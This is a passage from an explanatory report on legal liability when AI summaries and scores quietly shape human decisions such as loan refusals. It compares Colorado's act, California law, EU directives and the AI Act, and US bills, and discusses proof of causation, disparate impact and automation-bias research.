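The developer must then tell the lender about the product's known limitations and any update likely to affect its output. That would help when a lender tests a product properly and the developer later changes the model, a situation negligence law handles badly. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would also require a company that builds its product on another firm's AI to pass on that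 firm's documentation.

The lender must post a notice that it uses the technology, and a prominent link near the application form is enough. If it refuses an applicant, it has thirty days to describe in plain language the decision and the AI's part in it. Federal law already requires lenders to send refused applicants a notice, and the Colorado act lets them combine the two in one letter.

Suppose a retired teacher's pension is in her file but not in the summary. She can ask for the personal data the lender used. Under the August draft, that included what went into the system and what the system inferred about her, so she could see that it had rated her income as weak. She can then ask for a "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to reverse the decision and the training to review it, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not simply default to the AI's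 output. The reviewer therefore has to open her file, where the pension is easy to find.

She might get her loan within weeks, without having to prove that anyone was careless or knew about the defect. If 1,200 of the 6,000 people the lender refuses each year asked for a review, and reading each full file cost $50, the lender would pay $60,000 a year. The cost matters because the act requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

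The lender's ordinary decisions would not meet this standard, because its officers never look at the primary evidence. The act allows this because it requires a meaningful review only when an applicant has been refused and asks for one, so people who accept a refusal gain nothing from the requirement.

Deployers must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after a decision, which could help later investigators. The act mentions version numbers and lists of changes but does not expressly require deployers to keep the AI's output. The August draft went further in practice, because a deployer that could not explain how the AI influenced a decision would violate the disclosure duty. A director who bought a rating product that deletes everything would be taking a serious risk under that rule.

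### Presuming influence

Influence is hard to observe from outside, so the attorney general's rules presume it in some cases. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the version adopted on 19 November. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it includes something like a score or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or while deciding.

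The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who made the decision. It would help to show that this person independently analysed substantial information other than the AI output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but evidence of that review can probably rebut it. The presumption can't be rebutted if a manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

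An earlier draft, from October, presumed that an AI output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. This is a good statistical point, since an officer and a scoring tool that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree on about 90% of applications even if neither influences the other.

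The objection is weaker against a rebuttable presumption, which is meant to make the party with the evidence produce it. The lender can find out what an officer read, but an applicant cannot. Judging by Staney's quotations, the adopted version requires only that the decision-maker saw the output. This removes the faulty inference from agreement between the decision and the output, but it extends the presumption to more decisions. A decision that went against the AI now counts as evidence for the deployer.

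If the lender's summaries included the income rating, the lender would struggle to rebut the presumption, because its officers had read nothing else. Without the rating, the presumption probably would not arise. The act lets the attorney general clarify what "materially influence" means, but it excludes tools that only summarise, regardless of their influence.

### Sharing liability and limiting lawsuits

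The act creates no new private right of action, so an applicant cannot sue a lender merely for failing to send a notice. It leaves existing claims in place, and complying with the act is no defence to them. A deployer also cannot use its reliance on AI as an excuse under any other law.

In claims under Colorado's discrimination laws, the act divides damages between a covered product's developer and the business using it according to fault. Suppose such a product rates self-employed women's income too low, and a court awards one of them $50,000. If the developer was 60% at fault and the lender 40%, the developer owes $30,000 and the lender $20,000. The developer is liable only if the lender used the product as intended or agreed. The act does not make either liable for the other's share, so the woman could lose $30,000 if the developer went bankrupt, unless existing law makes the lender cover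 it.

Developers often try to shift such costs through an indemnity, a contract term that makes the customer pay the developer's damages. The act voids these terms where they would protect a developer or deployer from the consequences of its own part in unlawful discrimination, but companies can still buy insurance.

These rules do not cover the lender's ordinary negligence. A contract could still shift the cost of that negligence between the lender and the developer, and the thousand refused applicants would still have to show that they were owed a duty of care for their financial loss.

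### Enforcement and the court case

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company sixty days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation can't be fixed or was knowing or repeated. What the company knew therefore matters here too, but only in deciding whether it gets those sixty days.

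The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Quiet influence is rarely intentional, so it will probably be a low priority.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups complained about the short timetable for Colorado's AI rules and their conflicts with existing laws, while EPIC, a privacy organisation, and consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Staney notes that the adopted rules are not yet final.

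A court case has put enforcement on hold. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, which exists to challenge state AI laws, joined the same month. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, points out that xAI was challenging the earlier law, which Colorado repealed a few weeks later. Staney reports that the hold will last until two weeks after the judge rules. The duties still begin on 1 January, but a company that ignores them faces no immediate penalty.

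A state law stays in force despite the task force's objections unless a court rules against it or federal legislation overrides it (pre-emption). Colorado's act does not require any disclosure that federal law prohibits, which may avoid some conflicts.

### California and the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar argument in the *Moffatt* case.

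The law does not create a new claim, so the claimant still has to prove every element of an existing one. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame somebody else. The law therefore does little about quiet influence. The lender would never say that its software acted alone, because its best argument is that a human officer made each decision and acted reasonably.

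California's new regulations on automated decisions under its privacy law take effect on the same day as Colorado's act. Colorado's act covers technology that helps to "make, guide or assist" a decision, while California's regulations cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

California's threshold excludes decisions with human involvement, but a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An officer who signs after reading only a summary arguably fails the second requirement. If so, California's threshold could cover the lender more easily than Colorado's, even though it is stricter on paper. This argument is untested. It would also be more useful to job applicants than to borrowers, because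 the privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy rules already protect.

### Europe's product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Importers can also be liable, as can some sellers and online platforms when the victim has no manufacturer or importer in the EU to sue.

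It mostly doesn't cover deployers. A hospital that buys an AI system to summarise patients' records is not the system's manufacturer, although it could become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the system, putting its own name on it or building a system for its own use.

The directive also covers only certain harms to individuals:

- death and physical injury, along with medically recognised psychological harm;
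- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

The lender's applicants have suffered none of these harms, because neither purely financial loss nor discrimination on its own qualifies. A patient could have a stronger claim. Suppose a hospital's AI summary omits a penicillin allergy, the doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. The patient can sue the developer, and the developer cannot reduce the damages by showing that the doctor should have checked the full record.

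The developer might reply that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a dangerous health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The patient has a good answer, because the complaint is that the software failed to summarise records properly, whereas nothing was wrong with the newspaper as an object. Courts have not yet decided how this distinction applies to AI that produces text.

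The rules on evidence help when a fault is hidden in software. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, but the patient must still show that the presumed fact is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

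This means the patient has less to argue about why the software left out the allergy. It may not settle whether the doctor would have read the allergy in a complete summary and acted on it.

### The presumption Europe dropped

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims against both developers and deployers. Its main feature was a presumption of causation, under which courts would have treated a causal link as proved unless the defendant disproved it.

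The presumption would have applied if three conditions were met. The claimant had to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, such as a duty to monitor the system. It also had to be reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the AI's output, or its failure to produce one. Finally, the claimant had to prove that the output had caused the damage. The court would then presume the link between the defendant's fault and the output.

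Under the proposal, the lender's applicants would therefore still have had to prove that the summary changed the officer's decision, which is the hardest step for them. The Commission went further in the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, writing that the directive need not cover cases in which the AI "only provided information or advice" and a human took it into account before acting. It reasoned that causation in those cases is no harder to prove than without AI, because the damage can be traced to a human act.

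That reasoning does not work for quiet influence. The loan refusal is easy to trace to an officer, but the officer's act hides the missing income. Even if the directive had not been withdrawn, it might not have helped with AI summaries.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement between the member states and the European Parliament. Industry groups had argued that the directive would add another layer of rules on top of the AI Act and the new product rules. Its supporters, including Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, objected that without it, victims would face a different liability system in every country.

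### Deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies use high-risk AI but does not give victims a right to compensation. These companies, which the Act calls deployers, must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when a system makes or assists decisions about them in areas such as credit and employment. A person significantly harmed by a decision can request an explanation of the AI's role. Regulators can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its main duties.

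These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring. Until then, a European lender's main obligations come from older laws.

Data protection law is the most relevant of these. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the restriction can apply even when a loan officer signs the final decision. A court would have to extend this reasoning to cover a summary, which contains no score.

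The AI Act has its own exception for minor uses. An AI system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness is normally high-risk, but not if it performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. The recitals list indexing, searching and text processing as examples of low-risk file handling.

This wording is better for applicants than Colorado's. According to the recitals, any impact on the substance of a decision counts as material influence. A summary that omits income has such an impact, even if its developer calls it file handling. The exception also does not cover systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to evaluate somebody's economic situation. But the developer makes the initial classification and may believe that its summaries are harmless. A regulator would then need evidence from actual decisions to prove otherwise.

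### The AI LEAD Act and strict liability

US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, states and the federal government sue developers for defective designs and inadequate warnings, among other things. It would cover financial as well as physical harm, so the lender's applicants might have a claim, which they don't have under Europe's product rules.

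The applicants would mostly have to bring a claim under the bill against the developer. A deployer would be liable mainly if it had substantially modified or intentionally misused the system, and the lender did neither. The developer would probably answer that it had warned the lender about the missing income. If a court accepted that answer, the applicants could recover nothing under the bill, although the warning would be strong evidence in a negligence claim against the lender.

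Some people would go further and make companies liable for any harm their AI causes, without proof of a defect or carelessness. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, capped at €2 million for death or injury, but the Commission chose presumptions instead.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the classic argument for strict liability in 1980. Negligence gives people a reason to take precautions, but not to do less of a dangerous activity once they have taken them. Suppose the lender has taken every reasonable precaution, and its summaries save it $2 million a year but cost applicants $3 million. Under negligence it pays nothing and keeps using the summaries, whereas strict liability would make it owe the $3 million, so it would have to improve the summaries or abandon them.

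The lender would pay that much only if every refused applicant filed a claim. If one in ten did, it would owe $300,000 and still profit. Strict liability does not require the lender to tell applicants that AI affected their applications, so it would need a notice rule like Colorado's to work here.

A rule that applies only to AI can also favour a worse alternative. Suppose loan officers at another lender wrongly refuse 900 people a year when they read full files, and 600 when they use AI summaries. If each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $3,000, strict liability for AI-influenced decisions could make the lender pay $1.8 million a year if it uses summaries and nothing if it uses full files, even though that method harms 300 more people. The lender might well go back to full files. Legislators could avoid this by making lenders strictly liable for every wrongful refusal, but courts would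 then have to decide which ordinary credit refusals were wrong.

Strict liability works much better for AI that acts than for AI that advises. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, everyone can see the injury and what caused it, and strict liability removes most of what remains in dispute. But a lender can lawfully refuse applicants for many reasons, so a rejected applicant would first have to prove that the refusal was a mistake and that the AI caused it.

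The table compares the rules and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who is liable | What a claimant or regulator must prove | Does it cover quiet influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Deployers and developers, to the state | A breach of the duties on notice, records, review or documentation for AI that materially influences decisions | Yes for scores, rankings and recommendations; probably not for plain summaries or drafts |
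| California AB 316, in force | Whoever is liable under existing law | Every element of the existing claim | Only by removing a defence that deployers rarely need |
| EU Product Liability Directive, from 9 December 2026 | Mainly manufacturers, including software developers | Defect, damage and causation, with some presumptions | Yes for injury, property damage and data loss; no for a refused loan |
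| EU AI Liability Directive, withdrawn | Developers or deployers at fault | Fault, and damage caused by the AI's output | No, if the AI only informed or advised a person |
| EU AI Act deployer duties, from December 2027 | Deployers of high-risk AI, to regulators | Breach of a duty | Probably, if the output affects the substance of a decision in a high-risk area |
| US AI LEAD Act, a bill | Mainly developers | A ground such as a defective design or inadequate warning, plus harm and causation | Possibly, including financial loss, but seldom against the deployer |
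| General strict liability, a proposal | Deployers, developers or both | Damage and causation | Yes in principle, if the victim can prove that the AI changed the decision |

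## Can anyone prove that the AI changed the outcome?

An applicant who sues for compensation, whether in negligence or strict liability, has to prove that the summary changed the decision. This step is the first point of disagreement between people who think existing law can handle quiet influence and people who want to replace it. Rick Wagner, a Colorado trial lawyer, argues in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) that ordinary negligence law is enough, and that courts should ask whether reliance on the software was a "substantial factor" in producing the harm. Mukherjee and Chang, in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), call such inquiries "intractable" and would replace them with strict or no-fault liability.

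### One chance in six

The lender refuses 6,000 people a year and would have refused 5,000 of them without the summaries. If a court knows nothing else about an applicant, the chance that the summaries caused the refusal is

(6,000 − 5,000) / 6,000 = 1/6, or about 17%.

A civil claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not (above 50%). On this evidence all 6,000 claims fail, although the summaries certainly cost applicants $3 million.

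The chance passes 50% only if refusals more than double, from 5,000 to over 10,000. Some American courts apply the same test to statistical evidence about drugs and chemicals. In the *Daubert* litigation, a federal appeals court in 1995 wanted evidence that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

The test makes liability all or nothing when claims rest on the totals alone. A lender whose summaries raise refusals by 90% can defeat every such claim. If refusals rose to 12,000, the summaries would have caused 7,000 of them, or 58%, and all 12,000 applicants could win. The lender would then pay $36 million for $21 million of harm.

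The one-in-six figure also assumes that the summaries never helped anyone. They might sometimes omit debts as well as income, so that 400 people the lender would have refused now get loans. For total refusals to reach 6,000, the summaries must then have caused 1,400 other refusals. The chance that any given refused applicant was refused because of the summaries rises to 23%. If the two kinds of error balanced exactly, the refusal rate would not change and the analyst would see no effect.

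### What one applicant's file can show

Most claimants can offer a court more evidence than the totals. For example, the retired teacher's pension was in her file but not in the summary. If her income with the pension meets the lender's minimum, and nothing else counts against her, an officer who followed the lending policy would have approved her. Where a fixed rule decides the outcome, proving causation mostly means applying the rule again to the right figures.

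Even knowing only that a summary omitted income helps. If 1,500 of the 6,000 refused applicants had such summaries, and all 1,000 wrongful refusals were among them, each of the 1,500 has a 67% chance of having been wrongly refused. All 1,500 could win, including the 500 the lender would have refused anyway.

The AI's effect is harder to prove when the decision is discretionary. The court could have an experienced officer who does not know the outcome read the applicant's full file. Suppose such officers would approve 95% of the 1,000 people the summaries harmed and 5% of the 5,000 people the lender would have refused anyway. That is 950 victims and 250 others, so an applicant they approve has a 79% chance of being a victim. If the officers were less consistent and approved 90% of the victims and 20% of the others, the figures would be 900 and 1,000, the chance would drop to 47%, and the claim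 would fail. A lender whose officers often disagree is therefore harder to sue.

The Colorado Lawyer article also treats how the office actually used the software as evidence. From the late 1990s, insurers used a program called Colossus to value injury claims. It applied fixed rules, and insurers described it as advisory. Lawsuits and regulators' investigations found that it often anchored what claims staff offered, and Allstate settled with regulators in several states over its use of the program. Wagner distinguishes software that assists a person's judgment from software that replaces it in practice. Heavy caseloads, speed targets and extra paperwork for anyone who departs from the output suggest that the software is replacing judgment.

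Such evidence can show that software influenced an office's decisions overall, but it cannot distinguish the lender's 1,000 victims from the other 5,000. The "substantial factor" test does not solve this problem either, because under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which Wagner cites for the test, carelessness is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

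### Paying for a probability

Courts could instead make the lender pay each applicant in proportion to the chance that it caused the loss. A refused applicant with a one-in-six chance would receive a sixth of $3,000, or $500. The total for 6,000 people would be $3 million, exactly the harm the summaries caused. The legal scholar David Rosenberg argued for this approach in 1984 for cases of mass exposure to toxic substances.

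American courts already do something similar in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had allegedly cut a cancer patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with an earlier diagnosis, but Washington's Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Many states now compensate patients for a lost chance. A federal appeals court extended the idea to employment in *Bishop v. Gainer* (2001), upholding awards scaled to police officers' chances of promotion.

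The lender would pay the right total, but $2.5 million of it would go to people who lost nothing, while the 1,000 victims would share $500,000. This objection is more serious if the purpose of a lawsuit is to repair a wrong between two people than if it is deterrence. Many courts also confine lost-chance claims to medicine. Compensating people for lost chances suits cases that remain uncertain after someone has read the files. If a court did so earlier, it would underpay the retired teacher, who can prove her whole loss.

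A presumption of causation makes the lender bear the uncertainty instead. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once the government proves a pattern of intentional hiring discrimination, the employer has to show that it rejected each applicant for lawful reasons. If a court treated the lender's refusals the same way, the lender would owe $18 million unless it could rebut some of the claims. Reading all 6,000 files would cost $300,000 and should eliminate most of the 5,000 claims from people the lender would have refused anyway. The lender would therefore have a reason to gather evidence that no applicant could afford to gather. The presumption would be harsh on a lender that had lost its files innocently. Colorado's rules presume that a score or recommendation influenced a decision, but they do not presume that the applicant would otherwise have succeeded.

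### Suing together

A $3,000 loss rarely justifies a lawsuit. A class action solves this problem by letting a few people sue on behalf of many, but the members' claims must have enough in common. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion, largely because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion.

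Software can supply the common element those women lacked, because every officer at the lender reads summaries from the same product. The judge in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed older job applicants to proceed together partly because the same system had assessed them. But the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that every member of a class needs a concrete injury to recover damages in federal court. The 1,500 applicants whose summaries omitted income would therefore make a better class than all 6,000 who were refused, since the larger group includes 5,000 people whom the summaries may not have harmed.

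A regulator does not need to identify the victims if a statute lets it seek a penalty for the practice itself. It could show the scale of the harm with good evidence that the summaries add 1,000 refusals a year, and determine who lost a loan only when it distributed any compensation.

### Proving discrimination by its effects

Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effects on groups, without proof of intent. A claimant first shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The defendant can then justify the practice by a legitimate business need. Under most versions of the test, the claimant can respond that a less discriminatory practice would have met the same need.

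Suppose 10,000 of the lender's 50,000 applicants are over 65, and it used to refuse 10% of applicants in each age group. The summaries omit pensions, and refusals rise to 18% of the older group (1,800 people) and 10.5% of the younger group (4,200 people). If the two groups had the same chance of refusal, random variation would typically produce a difference of about 0.4 percentage points. The actual difference is 7.5 points, so random variation is not a plausible explanation.

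An individual older applicant would struggle to prove causation from these totals because the summaries caused only 800 of the 1,800 refusals in that group, or 44%. The group's claim can succeed on the same figures because the first step concerns the practice and the group. An individual who wants compensation may still have to show a personal loss.

Comparing only approval rates can also hide a disparity. Federal hiring guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The lender approves 82% of older applicants and 89.5% of younger ones, a ratio of 0.92, which would pass that test comfortably. Yet it refuses older applicants 1.7 times as often.

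The lender could defend the summaries by arguing that they save time. The applicants could reply that officers should check the original file before refusing anyone for low income. Officers would still save most of that time, so the defence looks weak on these facts.

### The American rules in 2026

Disparate impact is the closest fit in existing American law to a harm visible only in aggregate results, and federal agencies are abandoning it. An April 2025 executive order directed them to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact provisions for recipients of federal funds in December 2025. In January 2026, the housing department,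 HUD, proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules without replacing them and said courts should interpret the law, according to NLIHC, a housing group.

The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The federal employment regulator has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid accidental discrimination in hiring (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

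The most important change for the lender is to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had recognised an "effects test" for credit since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test effective 21 July 2026, and the regulation now states that the act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. If the lender's software omitted pensions by accident, no such evidence would exist.

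An agency cannot repeal a statute, so the effect of the CFPB's rule depends on the kind of decision. The federal employment statute itself contains the disparate-impact test. The Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so they remain available for mortgages. The change is likely to matter most for unsecured loans, credit cards and car finance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). It also affects older mortgage applicants, because the Fair Housing Act does not cover age.

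They could still sue under the credit act and ask a judge to reject the bureau's reading. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. Since 2024, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. But the act also protects creditors who comply in good faith with an official rule, so the lender might escape liability for refusals made before a court struck the rule down.

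On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued to overturn the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

State law is moving the other way. Fourteen attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, say in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable. California's legislature has passed a bill to step up enforcement in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

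New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated tools apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September. As Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association complains that a claimant can rely on census figures instead of the lender's own applicants and need not show a statistically meaningful gap. It also argues that lenders' safest response would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. The objection to census figures has some force as a matter of proof, because such figures, unlike the lender's own records, cannot show what a particular product did to the people who applied.

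### Do people notice the influence?

The officer who refused the loan will probably testify that the decision was their own. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed said the same about their own decisions. But experiments give good reason to doubt how much such testimony proves.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and varied the system's racial preferences. Participants chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the system favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time, the figure *BiasLab* cites. Some participants who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant were still vulnerable to the bias.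 All the participants were online volunteers making hypothetical choices, so the result may not carry over exactly to professional recruiters.

Even an effect that large would not prove an individual claim. If each choice is between two equally good candidates, each wins half the time without AI. If the candidate favoured by the AI now wins 90% of the time, the chance that a particular loser was rejected because of the AI is (90 − 50)/90, or 44%. Although the experiment proves beyond serious doubt that biased recommendations change decisions, a rejected candidate with no other evidence would still lose the claim.

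Experiments with writing assistants give more direct evidence about whether people notice an AI's influence. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an assistant suggested text that favoured one side. In a later survey, their opinions had moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. Similar arguments in a fixed block of text had less influence. The experiments measured opinions rather than loan decisions, but the finding about warnings suggests that telling loan officers "this summary may be incomplete" would not enable them to judge reliably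 how the summary had affected them.

Training and expertise also give incomplete protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Those who received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received advice without deliberate errors. The model dates from 2024 and a newer one would make fewer mistakes, but the experiment measured how doctors respond to a mistake once it appears.

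In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists invented ratings for a set of breast scans and told them the ratings came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the supplied rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped a lot, but very experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 45%. The radiologists could look at the scans themselves, whereas the lender's officers see only the summary.

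An AI system may also keep influencing people after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute found that people who had worked with a biased system kept making its characteristic errors afterward. If a lender stopped using AI summaries and went back to full files, refusals might therefore fall only slowly, and a before-and-after comparison would understate the summaries' effect. Officers who never used the summaries would be a better comparison group.

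### Running the software again

An expert can rerun the task the AI performed if somebody saved the model version, the settings, the instructions and the applicant's file. The expert can then change one fact in the file, run the product many times with each version of the file, and compare the results. Rickman used the same basic method when he changed only the sex in the care records. A court can't test a human clerk this way, because the clerk can't write last March's summary again as if the lawsuit had never happened.

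If the lender kept the original summary, it shows what the officer saw without a rerun. Rerunning the saved version helps explain why the income was missing, which matters most in a discrimination claim. Suppose the retired teacher is 68, and the saved version omits her pension in 60 of 100 runs. When the expert changes only her age, to 45, it omits the pension in 18 of 100. By the calculation used for the refusals, the chance that her age caused the omission is (60 − 18)/60, or 70%.

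She must then prove that the omission caused the refusal. The original officer cannot reread her file impartially, because they now know what the dispute is about. The expert could instead show both versions of the summary to other officers. If they refuse her 90% of the time when the summary omits her pension and 30% of the time when it includes it, the chance that the omission changed the decision is 67%.

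Each link is more likely than not, but if the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 70% of 67%, or 47%. A jury that considered each link separately might find for her, while one that multiplied the probabilities would not. In a negligence claim she would need only the second link, because she would complain that the pension was missing, whatever the reason.

The first half of the chain is therefore easier to prove when the influence came from software rather than a person. A lawyer can cross-examine a clerk about why they left out a pension, but the clerk may have forgotten, lie, or not know. The second half is no easier to prove with software. A party could have another AI model play the officer, as Lee and colleagues did with the financial summaries, but would then need evidence that the lender's officers react the way the model does.

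Practical problems can also defeat the first half. Developers retire old versions, and a model that runs on a developer's servers may give different answers to the same input. Running the model repeatedly can account for random variation, but it cannot replace a version that no longer exists. A court may also have to decide how much access the applicant's expert gets to a product the developer considers secret.

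### When human and machine have shaped each other

Mukherjee and Chang doubt that better records can solve the problem. They use the term "fluid agency" for AI systems that behave somewhat randomly, respond to earlier steps in the work, and adapt to the user. In their main example, a user gives a research agent a topic, and the agent chooses sources and a way to analyse them. It learns that the user prefers certain material and looks for more of it, and the user's next request builds on what it found. An idea in the final report could have begun with either of them. A log would record the order of the messages but not where the idea came from, and a second run can produce a completely different result because of small random differences early in the work.

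One view is that the law should stop tracing each contribution when reasonable record-keeping can't establish whether it came from a human or an AI. It should treat human and AI contributions as equivalent in allocating rights and responsibility. In tort, this would mean holding the enterprise liable, or creating strict-liability or no-fault schemes for particular sectors.

The lender's summaries hardly fit the description. The software receives a file and returns a page without adapting to the officer. Mukherjee and Chang distinguish simple image generators from fluid agents because a generator always performs the same task, even though its output is unpredictable. A summariser belongs with the image generators. The argument is much stronger for a recruiter who spends months refining job criteria with an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. Nobody could rerun those months, because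 the recruiter would have to repeat them.

Separating contributions and proving causation are different problems. When two people push a stalled car up a hill, nobody can say which of them moved it any particular metre, but it may be clear that neither could have moved it alone. In copyright cases, courts often need to know which parts of a work a human created, while in liability cases they need to know whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. They can sometimes answer the liability question even if they cannot separate the recruiter's work from the assistant's.

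Strict liability still requires proof of causation, and a no-fault scheme would not avoid the problem. Paying everyone whom the lender refused after its officers used AI would mean compensating all 6,000 applicants, whether or not the AI changed their outcome. To pay only the victims, administrators would have to identify them, perhaps by checking whether each applicant met the lending policy on the full file.

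For a claim against the lender, the Colorado Lawyer article offers a simpler answer to the entanglement problem. Wagner treats the software's output as part of the organisation's own conduct, because the organisation chose the software and built it into the work. The retired teacher can then compare the lender's whole process with a careful lender's, and ask whether the careful lender would have approved her. She does not have to separate the officer's judgment from the summary, since the lender is responsible for both. Separating them matters again if she sues the developer, or if the lender asks the developer to contribute to the damages.

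## Who ends up with the blame: reviewer, victim, developer or deployer

An applicant who proves that the summary changed the decision must still establish who owes compensation. The second disagreement is over whether the law makes the party that could have prevented the harm pay for it. Petrin's survey of early cases suggests that it mostly does. Critics reply that blame tends to fall on whoever signed the decision, or even on the victim, while those who built or bought the system escape it.

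### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a pattern in which a person takes the blame for an accident involving an automated system, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. She named the pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed is usually the nearest operator, who had little control over what the system did.

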